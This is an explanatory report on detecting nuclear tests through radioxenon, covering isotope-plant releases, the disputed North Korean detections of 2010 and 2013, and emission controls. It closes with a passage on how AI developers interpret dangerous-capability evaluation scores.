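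Raw stack data also need checking. The Chalk River monitor recorded a value every 30 seconds, and the organizers of the third challenge had to find outliers and gaps from calibration and maintenance before they could calculate daily totals. The data also lacked xenon-133m. To predict an isotope ratio at the station, an analyst needs release data for each isotope in the ratio.

Producers may want confidentiality because a detailed release record could show competitors when a plant processes its targets, how often it stops, and perhaps how much it produces. In 2018, Maurer and colleagues expected producers to supply daily values, if any. Daily totals reveal less about production than 15-minute records do, and the challenges suggest that they are nearly as useful with current sampling times. Fleurus, Lucas Heights and Chalk River all let researchers use their data for the challenges.

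The IDC has also begun to receive measured release data, following one of the workshops where isotope producers and monitoring experts meet. Confidentiality still complicates verification, because each government judges the evidence for itself, and a government that cannot see the release data has to trust someone else's conclusion that a plant explains a detection.

### Stack data in routine use at the UK data centre

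The UK National Data Centre has used stack data in its normal analysis. It operates a xenon system at Aldermaston, similar to those in the IMS, and flags significant detections for investigation. *Analysis of environmental radioxenon detections in the UK* (Goodwin, Davies and Britton, 2021) describes how analysts combine transport simulations with a real-time feed from the stack at Fleurus. They compare the plant's expected contribution with the measurement, as well as the ratios of the four xenon isotopes.

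According to Maurer and colleagues' summary of the UK group's findings, simulations based only on Fleurus generally predicted too little xenon. Transport errors probably contributed, as did older xenon, possibly from elsewhere, that had mixed with the fresh plume. The group considered it very unlikely that a detection in Europe would contain xenon from only one release at one facility. A real-time feed can therefore quickly show that Fleurus contributed to a sample, but an unexplained remainder is expected and not suspicious in itself.

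### Estimating an unknown source

If known plants do not explain a detection, the analyst can calculate which release would. For one place and time, the release is S = C/M. But a backward run gives a dilution factor for every place and hour, so a single detection is equally consistent with a large release where dilution was strong and a small release where it was weak.

Further samples help narrow down the source, including samples in which a station detected nothing. Suppose a station measures 1 mBq/m³ that no known plant explains, and two sites could be the source. The dilution factor is 10⁻¹⁶ per cubic metre for site A and 10⁻¹⁵ for site B, so the release would have been 10¹³ Bq from A or 10¹² Bq from B. A second station measures 0 ± 0.2 mBq/m³. For releases of these sizes, the model predicts 0.1 mBq/m³ at the second station from site A and 0.8 mBq/m³ from site B, so site A fits better.

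Bayesian source estimation puts a number on how much better. It gives each combination of place, time and amount a probability proportional to

prior probability × probability of the measurements if that release took place

If the measurement error follows a bell curve and the model is perfect, the second sample is about 2,600 times as probable with site A as with site B. If each prediction at the second station is uncertain by 50 per cent, the factor drops to about 10. The choice of model uncertainty can thus turn a near-certain identification into a modest preference. (A full calculation would also vary the size of each release instead of fixing it from the first sample.)

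Other evidence enters through the prior probability. If a seismic record gives the place and time of an explosion, the analyst only has to estimate the amount of xenon and the delay before it leaked out. Without such a record, the analyst may have to consider the whole region upwind and several weeks of possible release times. Liu and colleagues note that such complex cases are still hard to solve analytically. A computer can instead calculate the probability of many possible releases and show which places and times remain plausible.

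The known plants belong in the same calculation as any unknown source. If an analyst first subtracts a fixed plant contribution and then estimates the source of the remainder, an error in the subtraction can lead the analyst to infer a source that never existed. Treating the plant's contribution as uncertain is safer, because the calculation can then assign more or less of the xenon to the plant. In the Charlottesville sample of 2 August 2014, the remaining 14.5 mBq/m³ would then count mainly as evidence of an error in the predicted plume, unless other samples also indicated a separate source.

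## Disputed and attributed xenon detections in East Asia

In April 2013, stations in Japan and Russia measured xenon that researchers attribute to a North Korean nuclear test seven weeks earlier. In May 2010, stations in the same region had measured much fresher xenon along with other fission products, and researchers still dispute whether these came from a secret test. The 2010 measurements gave more isotopic information, but there was no confirmed explosion to connect them with, whereas seismic stations had already recorded an explosion before the 2013 measurements.

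### The detections of April 2013

North Korea carried out the test on 12 February 2013, and 94 seismic stations recorded it. Takasaki, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected xenon-133 and xenon-131m in three samples between 7 and 9 April. Ussuriysk, about 400 kilometres from the site, detected both isotopes in two samples on 12 and 13 April. All five samples were Level C, which means they were unusual for the station. The strongest contained more than 1 mBq/m³ of xenon-133.

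That amount alone would not have stood out for long, since Takasaki measured more on six occasions in 2015 without any known link to a test. The xenon-131m made the detection unusual. In *Radioxenon detections in the CTBT International Monitoring System*, Ringbom, Axelsson and colleagues (2014) concluded that the xenon probably came from the February test and described the observations as unique in the measurement history of both stations.

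The concentrations of the two isotopes were unusual for Takasaki, but Liu and colleagues found that their ratio was not. Old civil xenon spread through the atmosphere can have the same ratio as old xenon from a test, but its concentration is normally low. Only 0.07 per cent of the xenon-133 remains 55 days after an explosion, so a plume that still contains 1 mBq/m³ at such a distance must come from a large initial amount.

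Liu and colleagues report a xenon-133/xenon-131m ratio of 0.1 to 1 for the three Takasaki samples. They probably inverted the label, because reconstructions of the release contain more xenon-133 than xenon-131m. If so, xenon-133 was 1 to 10 times as active as xenon-131m. The table shows how long gas of different origins takes to reach that range, calculated with the fission yields and half-lives used earlier.

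| Origin of the gas | Days until the ratio falls to 10 | Days until it falls to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion, xenon stays with its iodine | 42 | 70 |
| Explosion, xenon separates after one day | 75 | 107 |
| Steady reactor fuel, xenon stored without its iodine | 39 | 70 |

The ratio is therefore consistent with an explosion at any time within a period of about two months, or with reactor gas stored for several weeks before release.

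### What the seismic record added

The seismic record gave analysts the date of the explosion, so they only had to check whether the xenon ratio was possible 55 days after fission. It is, provided that the xenon stayed with its iodine for most of that time. This check is fairly weak, since nobody knows how long the gas and the iodine stayed together, but a plume with fresh xenon-135 would have failed it because it could not have come from a February explosion.

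In its statement of 23 April 2013, the CTBTO called the ratio consistent with fission more than 50 days earlier and named the test site as a possible source. Its radionuclide expert Mika Nikkinen added that a reactor or other nuclear activity could have released the xenon under certain conditions. The organization was still trying to rule out other sources, he said, but had no information about such a release. By June, Ringbom (2013), in *Analysis of the Connection Between Radioxenon Samples Collected in the IMS*, considered it "very likely" that the test was the cause, while the 2014 journal article used the word "likely".

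The seismic record also gave analysts a reason, independent of the xenon measurements, to place the source in North Korea. Inverse modelling searches for the release that best reproduces the measurements. Applied to 57 xenon-133 samples from four stations, it gave two possible source regions, North Korea and an area near the border between China and Mongolia. The border region became less likely when the calculation gave less weight to low concentrations, which probably included xenon from civil sources. Modelling with xenon-131m instead gave similar regions, but the area around the test site was the most likely. These results assume that a single source produced the signal.

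The amounts are also plausible. Ringbom and colleagues estimate that each release contained 7 × 10¹¹ Bq of xenon-131m, or 1 to 10 per cent of the xenon from a 10,000-tonne explosion. With a dilution factor of 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre, the air at the station would contain 0.7 mBq/m³. Their explanation of all the observations requires more than one release, but the inverse modelling found only one clear release, between 4 and 7 April, and some very uncertain ones. The ratios could not show whether the device used uranium or plutonium.

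### The civil sources around North Korea

The alternative source that most complicates attribution is North Korea's own reactor at Yongbyon, roughly 330 kilometres from the test site. According to Goodwin, Britton and Davies, in *A Consideration of Radioxenon Detections Around the Korean Peninsula*, earlier modelling found that xenon from the test site usually stays distinct from the plumes of known emitters, but it left out Yongbyon. When Goodwin and colleagues simulated both sites for a period around the end of 2017, the two plumes had merged by the time they reached Takasaki. The paper also considers two Chinese isotope plants and power stations in China, Japan and South Korea.

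A release of stored gas from Yongbyon could thus have had the right ratio and arrived on much the same wind, so the xenon alone does not rule out the reactor as the source. But the reactor explanation requires an unreported release of old gas that happened, by coincidence, within weeks of a known explosion and in an amount that the explosion would also explain. This is a good reason to prefer the test as the explanation, though it is not proof.

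Knowing that an explosion took place is not always enough to attribute a xenon detection to it. After North Korea's test in January 2016, stations measured elevated xenon-133 consistent with a delayed release from the test site. They detected no other radioactive xenon isotopes, so a civil source remained possible. The 2013 attribution required both the seismic record and the unusual amount of xenon-131m.

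### Barium and xenon in May 2010

The measurements in 2010 came from four stations, one of them a South Korean national station outside the IMS.

| Station | Dates in May 2010 | Isotopes | Highest concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geojin, South Korea | 13 | Xenon-133 | 2.45 mBq/m³ |
| | | Xenon-135 | 10.01 mBq/m³ |
| Takasaki, Japan | 15–19 | Mainly xenon-133 | 1.49 mBq/m³ |
| Okinawa, Japan | 15–23 | Barium-140 and lanthanum-140 | 0.082 mBq/m³ (barium) |
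| Ussuriysk, Russia | 15–19 | Lanthanum-140 | 0.012 mBq/m³ (as barium) |

De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, argued that a small underground test on 11 May explains these detections. His most important evidence is the barium-140. A sealed test should keep barium underground because it is not a gas, but barium-140 forms from xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of 13.6 seconds. If some of that gas escapes within seconds of an explosion, it decays in the air to caesium and then to barium, which attaches to dust that filters can catch.

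The Okinawa station detected no iodine-131, iodine-133 or tellurium-132, which normally accompany barium-140 after a reactor accident. Evidently only noble gases had escaped, and De Geer could not see how a reactor would hold back everything else while releasing xenon within seconds. There were precedents for an explosion doing so, since Swedish filters had caught debris rich in barium-140 after shallow underground explosions in the Soviet Union in 1966 and 1971.

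Xenon releases from isotope plants, which usually complicate such arguments, cannot produce the same signal. The plants dissolve their targets hours or days after the targets leave the reactor, when no xenon-140 remains.

*Reinforced evidence of a low-yield nuclear test in North Korea* (De Geer, 2013) added cerium-141 to the evidence for a test. Cerium-141 descends from xenon-141, a gas with a half-life of only 1.73 seconds. De Geer calculated from the proportions of cerium and barium that the gas had taken 8 to 9 seconds to reach the air. He considers cerium-141 decisive evidence of an explosion.

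The two cerium measurements, 0.50 ± 0.23 and 0.28 ± 0.09 microbecquerels per cubic metre, are only about two and three times their uncertainties, whereas the barium signal in the first Okinawa sample was more than 20 times its uncertainty. The laboratories had not reported cerium at first, and in 2012 De Geer argued that it was apparently absent because xenon-141 decays too fast to escape. An explanation that fits both the presence and the absence of cerium gains only modest support from either.

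### Two clocks that disagreed

Barium-140 decays to lanthanum-140, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the barium formed. De Geer's first calculation dated the barium's formation to 06:00 UTC on 11 May, with a range from the start of 10 May to the end of 11 May. The result depends heavily on a correction for gamma rays that strike the detector at the same time. Without the correction, the range would start more than three and a half days later.

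The xenon at Geojin gave a different date. Its xenon-135/xenon-133 ratio was 4.1. In the explosion calculations by Liu and colleagues, the ratio is 7.9 after one day and 1.3 after two, so 4.1 corresponds to about 33 hours after an explosion. Counting back from the middle of the sampling period gives about 08:00 on 12 May, some eight hours after the end of the barium range.

In 2012 De Geer resolved the difference by assuming that the xenon had separated from its iodine within minutes, which leaves a higher proportion of xenon-135. But such gas should also contain measurable xenon-133m, and South Korea had reported none. He therefore also assumed an earlier test, in mid-April in the same or an adjacent cavity, that had left old xenon-133 behind. The best fit required 45 times as much old xenon-133 as fresh and worked only for a uranium device. He cited as support a xenon plume at Takasaki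 around 20 April and a North Korean newspaper report on 12 May of a successful fusion experiment on 15 April.

In *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate* (38 North, 2015), Jeffrey Lewis called this scenario extraordinarily artificial because it required two undetected tests about a month apart in the same chamber. He also mentioned a radiochemist who accepted that there had been an explosion but thought a single one explained the data better.

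In 2013, De Geer himself abandoned the hypothesis of an April test. His new explanation was that molten rock had trapped tellurium, which decays to iodine and then to xenon. Most of the tellurium that leads to xenon-135 decays within about a minute, but the tellurium that leads to xenon-133 takes hours. If the rock solidifies after 11 to 16 minutes, it traps much of the future xenon-133 and little of the future xenon-135, so the remaining gas looks younger than it is. This explanation is simpler than positing a second test, but nobody measured the solidification time, and the value was chosen to make the age estimates agree.

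Even that assumption may be unnecessary. Ihantola and colleagues in Finland re-analysed the barium and lanthanum data and, according to De Geer, obtained 16:00 on 12 May. De Geer recalculated their result with a different treatment of the uncertainties and got 17:10 on 11 May, the same as in his own new analysis. The probability stays above half its peak value for about 2.2 days, or roughly 26 hours on either side of the peak. The xenon date of 08:00 on 12 May is only 15 hours from the peak, so the two estimates already overlap.

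An explosion on the morning of 12 May would also explain the missing xenon-133m. Liu and colleagues calculate that about 33 hours after an explosion, xenon-133m has roughly 6 per cent of the activity of xenon-133. At Geojin this would be 0.15 mBq/m³, below De Geer's estimated detection limit of 0.2 mBq/m³.

### The replies from transport modelling and seismology

Wright (2013), in *Low-Yield Nuclear Testing by North Korea in May 2010*, used the transport model HYSPLIT to test possible origins in North and South Korea, Japan, Russia, China and Taiwan. The most likely origin was close to the declared test site, and the xenon calculations were consistent with a test of up to a few hundred tonnes. De Geer adds that Wright searched nuclear installations in the region and found no alternative source.

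Wotawa's modelling, as De Geer reports it, also supports a North Korean origin, but the best-fitting site depends partly on the date. A release from Hagap, a tunnel site farther south-west, fits De Geer's date of 11 May, while a release from the declared test site fits best about ten hours later. Wotawa found a prompt release followed by a delayed one after 1 to 1.5 days, which would fit a test that leaked immediately and again when workers ventilated the tunnel.

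The seismic evidence limits the size of any explosion. In 2012 De Geer assumed that an explosion of up to 50 tonnes could go unnoticed outside North Korea. Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012), in *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, then searched the seismic records from five days in his scenarios. By De Geer's account, they ruled out any explosion on 11 May above about one tonne near the test site, or slightly more elsewhere in the country, if the device was in firm contact with the rock.

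But the releases were too large for a one-tonne explosion. Wotawa's estimates correspond to all the xenon-140 from 3 tonnes of uranium fission or 9 tonnes of plutonium fission, so the explosion must have been at least that large. An explosion on 11 May is therefore possible only if it took place in a cavity that weakened the seismic waves, a technique called decoupling. Decoupling is feasible, since a 21-tonne American tunnel test in 1985 produced signals 44 to 70 times weaker than normal. De Geer regards the strong prompt leak as a sign of decoupling, because an air-filled cavity stays under high pressure.

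The argument for 11 May now requires decoupling, whereas in 2012 decoupling only raised the upper limit on the yield from 50 to 200 tonnes. The escaped fraction has also grown, from De Geer's 1 to 10 per cent of the possible yields to 15 per cent, based on a prompt release equivalent to 3 tonnes from a 20-tonne explosion. That release had to pass through the barriers within ten seconds.

Zhang and Wen later identified a small seismic event that might have been the missing explosion. 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) describes it as later than De Geer's first estimate but consistent with other radionuclide analysis. The limit for 11 May would not apply if the event took place on 12 May. The first media report of North Korea's fusion announcement appeared more than seven hours before the event, so if the event was the test, the announcement cannot have referred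 to it, and De Geer loses one of his supporting arguments. Small seismic events can also have natural or industrial causes, and satellite images of the area were inconclusive.

### How much of the 2010 argument survives

The best-supported inference is that the barium-140 came from a very rapid release of fission gas. None of the seismic objections accounts for the barium in another way. Two sets of transport calculations also reasonably support an origin in North Korea, although neither can rule out every unknown source.

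The details are much less certain. De Geer has withdrawn his claim of an April test, and with it the mixture of old and fresh xenon that had required uranium. He still considers uranium more likely than plutonium, but now partly because of the disputed announcement and partly because plutonium would have brought xenon-133m close to the detection limit. He also lowered his yield estimate to between about one tonne and some tens of tonnes. Measurements from Takasaki provide little evidence, because power reactors often affect the station and a xenon-135 signal there on 18 May was about 5,000 times too strong relative to xenon-133 to fit the Geojin plume.

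Much of the xenon analysis depends on a single sample. A South Korean politician disclosed the two Geojin concentrations, and the politician's office confirmed them to De Geer in 2012, but he had to estimate their uncertainties and the limit for xenon-133m. Later samples from the same station might settle the date and perhaps the fuel, but South Korea has not published any. De Geer leaves open two alternatives that he considers very unlikely: an explosion just across the Chinese or Russian border, and a deliberate release of radioactive material to test or provoke the monitoring system.

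The National Interest's *Did North Korea Conduct a Secret Nuclear Test in 2010?* calls the case "not proven". That is a fair verdict on whether there was a test, but perhaps too cautious about the barium. The article points out that an on-site inspection could have answered the question if the treaty had been in force and North Korea had been a member. For the larger test of 2009, De Geer estimates that xenon-133 at ground level could have reached several thousand becquerels per cubic metre after two weeks, over a million times the concentration at Geojin. A much smaller test would leave less, but xenon from civil sources would hardly matter at such levels.

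### The accusations of 2025 and 2026

President Trump revived the question of small secret tests in late 2025 when he accused Russia and China of conducting them. The US State Department had expressed concerns about both countries since 2019. AP's April 2026 account of the accusations mentions no xenon or other radionuclide evidence. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, responded that his country would resume testing only if the United States did so first.

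Robert Floyd of the CTBTO did not confirm or reject any particular accusation in the remarks that AP reported. He vouched for the network's sensitivity and said that if a state developing a weapon tested it, everyone would know. The claim is reasonable for explosions the size of North Korea's declared tests. The events of 2010, when even the detection of several isotopes did not produce agreement, suggest that it is too optimistic for explosions of a few tonnes.

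The lack of radionuclide evidence does not refute the accusations either. A 10-tonne explosion leaves about 10¹⁴ Bq of xenon-133 after three days. If 0.1 per cent of it escapes and the dilution factor is 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre, the concentration at a station would be 0.1 mBq/m³, half the minimum a good system can detect.

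## Reducing xenon releases at the plants

Subtracting a plant's xenon from a measurement always leaves some uncertainty, even with good weather models and stack data. It would be better for the plants to release less xenon, which Nikkinen (2013) calls the optimal solution in *Gas Background and Radiopharmaceutical Facilities*. The technology exists, and one large plant was using it by 2011, but most of the others have had little reason to pay for it.

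### A limit of 5 × 10⁹ becquerels a day

Isotope producers asked monitoring scientists how much a plant could release without noticeably affecting the network. *Maximum Reasonable Radioxenon Releases from Medical Isotope Production Facilities* (Bowyer, Kephart and colleagues, 2013) proposes 5 × 10⁹ Bq a day. The level had to have minimal effect on the stations and be achievable for a large producer in normal operation. According to Bowyer's 2021 review, the calculations pointed to a range of 1 to 10 × 10⁹ Bq a day, in which the network could observe a plant's releases in most circumstances. The proposed 5 × 10⁹ is a rule of thumb from the middle of that range.

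A rough calculation shows why the limit is reasonable. With the dilution factors that Auer and colleagues gave for a distance of about 1,000 kilometres, a release of 5 × 10⁹ Bq produces at most 0.05 mBq/m³ at the station, a quarter of the lowest concentration a good system can detect. A plant much closer to a station could still cause detections, so Bowyer (2014), in *Emissions from Fission-Based Medical Isotope Production*, calls the limit acceptable for most locations.

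The table compares the limit with estimated xenon-133 releases. The figures for Fleurus and Petten are annual values from Matthews, Achim and colleagues (2011), in *WOSMIP II*, divided by 365. The others are the 2014 estimates given earlier. The last column shows how much longer each plant would have to hold all its xenon to bring its releases down to the limit.

| Plant | Release (Bq per day) | Multiple of the limit | Extra holding time |
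|---|---|---|---|
| Pelindaba | 3.3–6.8 × 10¹³ | 6,600–13,600 | 67–72 days |
| Fleurus | 3.6 × 10¹² | 720 | 50 days |
| Lucas Heights | 1.9 × 10¹² | 380 | 45 days |
| Jakarta | 1.7–9.9 × 10¹¹ | 34–200 | 27–40 days |
| Petten | 2 × 10⁹ | 0.4 | none |

If all 13 isotope plants in Kalinowski's inventory met the limit, they would together release at most 6.5 × 10¹⁰ Bq a day, about 4 per cent of the estimated total from power reactors. Most of the background would come from the reactors. A station like Schauinsland would still measure xenon regularly, as it did during the 2008 stoppage, but a station that now receives xenon mainly from distant isotope plants would measure much less.

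### Holding the gas until it decays

The simplest method is to pump the gas from the dissolved targets into a sealed tank and wait. Thirty days reduce the four isotopes by very different amounts:

| Isotope | Half-lives in 30 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Xenon-131m | 2.5 | 6-fold |
| Xenon-133 | 5.7 | 53-fold |
| Xenon-133m | 13.7 | 13,000-fold |
| Xenon-135 | 79 | practically complete |

Storage also makes the gas look less like gas from a recent explosion. Gas from a target irradiated for five days starts with a xenon-133/xenon-131m ratio of about 890, which falls to about 98 after 30 days in the tank. This is below the ratio of 174 for steady reactor fuel and far below the threshold of 500 that Liu and colleagues proposed for a warning flag. Xenon-131m makes up a larger share of the remaining gas, but the plant releases only a sixth as much of it as it would without storage, so the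 xenon-131m is also less likely to obscure an explosion's isotope ratio.

The plant has to store the gas rather than the targets. Keller describes holding the target material before processing, but only 0.05 per cent of the molybdenum-99 would remain after 30 days.

Matthews and colleagues describe how operators at Lucas Heights collect the gas in evacuated tanks under the floor and store it for four to six weeks, which reduces its xenon-133 by a factor of 40 to 260. The plant still releases hundreds of times the proposed limit because xenon also escapes in other ways. Plastic hoses failed, gas leaked when operators disconnected purification columns, and stored columns slowly released more. The operators fitted steel-braided hoses, spring-loaded valves, sealed storage containers and a second buffer tank to maintain the vacuum. Emptying a buffer tank still caused some of the plant's largest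 xenon pulses in 2013.

Small leaks matter more the longer a plant stores its xenon. If 1 per cent of the xenon-133 bypasses the tank, 30 days of storage reduce the total release 35-fold instead of 53-fold, and 60 days reduce it 97-fold instead of 2,800-fold. With that leak, no storage time can reduce the release more than 100-fold, so a plant that needs a 700-fold reduction must find and close nearly every leak.

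### Charcoal beds and silver zeolite

A charcoal bed delays xenon without storing the whole gas stream. Xenon atoms repeatedly stick to the charcoal and come loose, so they move through the bed much more slowly than the carrier gas. *Abatement Case Study* (Doll, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) models a hypothetical plant that sends about 2 × 10¹⁴ Bq of xenon-133 a day through eight large beds. At 21 °C the beds hold the xenon for about 35 days, and the plant releases 1.3 × 10¹² Bq a day. This satisfies its regulator but is 260 times the proposed limit.

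They compared two ways of reaching the limit, both built into the plant from the start:

| | Eight more beds | Cooling the original beds to −6 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated cost | $7.3 million | $272,000, plus a gas dryer if needed |
| Operation | Little maintenance | Electricity, monitoring, new coolers about every 15 years |

The plant would need to hold its xenon for about 80 days to bring the release below the limit. Doll and colleagues calculate that 16 beds would hold it for about 70 days and that this would be enough, but 70 days of decay would leave nearly 2 × 10¹⁰ Bq a day, almost four times the limit. The producer expects each bed to hold xenon for five days, slightly longer than in the model, in which case 16 beds would be just enough.

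Cooling is far cheaper but easier to disrupt. In the model, warming from −6 °C to 0 °C increases the release more than fivefold, from 5 × 10⁹ to 2.8 × 10¹⁰ Bq a day. Radioactive decay also heats the beds unevenly, and the first bed produces about 1,200 of the 1,400 watts. Adding either system to an operating plant would cost much more, because workers have limited access to the radioactive areas and the regulator may have to approve the changes.

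Matthews and colleagues describe a colder charcoal system designed for Fleurus. At −78 °C it would hold xenon for about 45 days and reduce xenon-133 by a factor of up to 400. Even if all of the plant's xenon passed through it, the plant would still release about 9 × 10⁹ Bq a day, nearly twice the limit.

Space is a particular problem in old buildings, so researchers have looked for materials that hold more xenon than charcoal. Gueibe, Rutten and colleagues (2022) tested silver-treated zeolites, which are porous minerals, in *Application of silver-exchanged zeolite for radioxenon mitigation*. At room temperature, the best one held 18 to 210 times as much xenon as a typical nuclear-grade charcoal, depending on the xenon concentration and the carrier gas. It also avoids charcoal's fire risk.

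The zeolite costs far more than charcoal, so a plant would have to reuse it. Gueibe and colleagues heated it to drive out the xenon and found no significant loss of capacity over 20 cycles. Moist gas and warming to 60 °C did reduce its capacity. It withstood a large dose of gamma radiation, but beta radiation from a typical batch could deliver the same dose to a sample of that size in about three hours. These laboratory results are promising but do not yet show that the material would last in a plant.

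### Alkaline dissolution and production without fission

Matthews and colleagues report that the plant at Petten, which dissolves its aluminium-clad targets in alkali, handled 680,000 curies of xenon-133 a year (2.5 × 10¹⁶ Bq) and released 20 curies, or 0.003 per cent. They credit the chemical process, efficient gas treatment and a skilled staff, so a plant that changed only its chemistry might not do as well. Keller calls converting a plant from acid to alkali the most expensive way to reduce releases.

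Producers can avoid xenon by making molybdenum-99 from other molybdenum isotopes. A reactor can add a neutron to molybdenum-98, or an accelerator can produce gamma rays that knock a neutron out of molybdenum-100. Neither process splits uranium, so neither makes xenon. The disadvantage is that the product remains mixed with the rest of the molybdenum target, since chemical processing cannot separate isotopes of the same element.

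Making isotopes with an accelerator can still produce xenon. The American company SHINE planned to use an accelerator to produce neutrons that split uranium in a solution. Matthews and colleagues put the expected xenon-133 from its pilot plant at about 5,500 curies (2 × 10¹⁴ Bq) before any trapping.

### Marking the gas with a tracer

Another proposal is to make the released xenon recognizable. *Tracers for radiopharmaceutical production facilities* (Biegalski, Bowyer and Haas, 2013) examines tracers because plants might never reduce their releases below what stations can detect. Irradiating one gram of ordinary xenon with the uranium targets would shift the isotope ratios noticeably. It would also produce xenon-125, xenon-127 and xenon-129m, which stations could measure with their existing equipment. Adding caesium or barium would require impractically large amounts.

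The plant would then release more radioactivity, and Keller expects this to raise public concern. A technical objection is that the change in the ratios comes largely from extra xenon-131m, which can hide an explosion. Matthews and colleagues called tracers feasible but in need of further evaluation, and Bowyer's 2021 review still mentions them only as a subject of study.

### The workshops and the pledge

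Since July 2009, producers and monitoring experts have met at the Workshop on Signatures of Medical and Industrial Isotope Production, or WOSMIP. The name later changed, with "Man-made" replacing "Medical and Industrial", because other sources also contribute to the background. At the early meetings, each group mainly explained its work to the other, and the second meeting, in 2011, concentrated on reducing releases.

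The Institute for Radioelements (IRE), which runs the Fleurus plant, signed the first pledge with the CTBTO in June 2013. Four more producers followed at the Vienna workshop that November, according to the CTBTO's *Breakthrough in mitigating radioxenon emissions* (2013). Producers promise to reduce releases "as far as reasonably practicable", but the terms set no numerical limit. Producers also promise to look for ways to share their monitoring data and to help explain unusual detections on request. In return, the CTBTO offers expertise and technical support.

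By the start of the 2015 workshop in Brussels, six producers had signed:

| Producer | Country | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| IRE | Belgium | Operating plant |
| ANSTO (Lucas Heights) | Australia | Operating plant |
| PT INUKI, formerly PT Batan Teknologi | Indonesia | Operating plant |
| Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute | South Korea | Planned plant |
| Coquí RadioPharmaceuticals | United States | Planned plant |
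| NorthStar Medical Radioisotopes | United States | Process without xenon releases |

NorthStar stated when it signed that its process emits no radioxenon (Imaging Technology News, 2014). Therefore, only three of the six had existing releases to reduce, and the two largest sources, Pelindaba and Chalk River, were not on the list. The CTBTO's *Mitigating Effects of Xenon Emissions* (2015) reports that ten companies had made commitments by the end of the workshop.

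### What has changed since the limit was proposed

At the 2015 workshop, several producers said they would work towards releasing no more than 5 × 10⁹ Bq a day, and one major producer said it already met this goal in routine operation. The CTBTO's *WOSMIP V* (2015) does not name that producer or give its measurements, though Petten's reported releases were low enough to meet the goal. The International Atomic Energy Agency also started a research project to develop guidelines for reducing releases.

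*Radioxenon Project*, from the Belgian Nuclear Research Centre (SCK•CEN), describes the design and construction of a mobile xenon trap with European Union funding. The project ended successfully in 2015, but the trap can reduce a plant's annual releases only to the extent that the plant's xenon passes through it.

In March 2024, Doll and colleagues still described the use of additional abatement as limited because of its cost. They give typical plant releases as 2 × 10⁹ to 1.1 × 10¹³ Bq a day, and the top of that range is 2,200 times the proposed limit. When Chalk River ended routine molybdenum-99 production in 2016, its releases fell by about 2 × 10¹³ Bq a day. That is roughly three times the estimated combined releases from Fleurus, Lucas Heights and Jakarta, the three operating plants that first signed the pledge. Even if those three had fully met the pledge, total releases would have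 fallen by less than they did at Chalk River, although the three plants' releases matter more to nearby stations.

New plants offer the best opportunity to reduce releases, since controls cost least when planned before construction. In 2014, Bowyer hoped that the planned South Korean plant would release less than 10¹² Bq a day. A release of 10¹² Bq a day would be 200 times the proposed limit. With a dilution factor of 10⁻¹⁵ per cubic metre, it would add 1 mBq/m³ at a station, nearly twice Takasaki's 95th percentile in 2015. *Potential impact of releases from a new Molybdenum-99 production facility* (Bowyer, Eslinger and colleagues, 2014) examined this region because it is among the most important for detecting nuclear tests.

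The operator of the American monitoring stations raised a similar concern at the 2011 workshop about a possible plant in Lynchburg, Virginia. The plant would be less than 100 kilometres from the Charlottesville station and directly upwind. The operator expected the xenon to exceed the range of the station's detector and make the detector useless for monitoring. Moving the station would require the signatories' approval and might not help much, because weather systems spread releases across the eastern United States.

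### Who pays and who benefits

Health rules give producers little reason to reduce releases further. Matthews and colleagues report a highest calculated average of 96.6 Bq/m³ near Belgian facilities, which would give a person 4.2 microsieverts a year, compared with the usual public limit of 1,000. That concentration is almost 500,000 times the lowest a monitoring station can detect, so a release can be harmless to people nearby and still interfere with the network's monitoring. The test-ban treaty does not limit xenon releases either.

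The producer pays for the equipment, but every state that uses the monitoring data benefits. Emmy Hoffmann of ANSTO said in 2015 that the effect on the monitoring stations was the only reason to reduce releases. Yudiutomo Imardjoko of PT INUKI was more optimistic and said that three years of work with the CTBTO had not cost much. His experience may not apply to a larger or more complicated plant, such as Fleurus, where the xenon comes from several production steps.

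Interrupting production to install equipment could also affect patients. In 2011, more than half the reactors that irradiated targets were over 40 years old, and repeated breakdowns had already caused shortages. The monitoring experts accept this constraint and ask for lower xenon releases without cutting production. But Bowyer argues that better analysis alone will never be enough.

A national regulator can require emission cuts that are voluntary under the pledge. In Australia, ANSTO had to keep its emissions below their 1999 level while it increased molybdenum production. A similar licence condition for a new plant could require cooled charcoal beds while they are still cheap to install.

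## AI evaluation results that do not separate permitted from prohibited capability

The same AI test result can have a harmless or a dangerous explanation, as can a xenon detection downwind of an isotope plant. Before releasing a new language model (a system that answers questions, writes code and can operate other software), companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks. These tests measure skills that vaccine researchers and network defenders also need. A high score therefore rarely proves that a model is dangerous, and developers often add safeguards without such proof.

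### From a test score to a threshold decision

A capability evaluation starts with a definition of the harm. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* to decide what safeguards a model needs, based on two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, it defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and it requires safeguards for a model that reaches Critical even during development.

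Nobody can test this harm directly, since that would mean asking volunteers to make a weapon, so developers use substitutes. A summary of Anthropic's 2025 *System card* for Claude Opus 4 lists substitutes such as virology tasks, questions about bioweapons, attempts to evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders, and trials that measure how much the model helps people plan to acquire a weapon. Evaluators often compare the scores with those of human experts. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group then recommends the level of safeguards.

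A low score is easier to interpret than a high one. A model that does much worse than experts on questions a weapon maker would have to answer probably can't guide a novice, provided the testers elicited its best performance. If a model does better than experts, a novice using it may still fail for other reasons. According to a post published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, companies could until recently use low biology scores to help rule out risk. Models now beat experts on most of these tests, so companies can no longer use the scores this way.

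A high score on a biology or security test may show any of the following:

- General competence: the model has become better at reasoning and following instructions, which raises its scores on almost every test. The METR post notes that many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across fields.
- A dual-use capability: the model can do something specific that serves both legitimate and prohibited purposes, such as working out why a virus failed to grow.
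- The ability to complete a prohibited task: the model can take a user through all the steps to a weapon or an attack, including those that the test left out.

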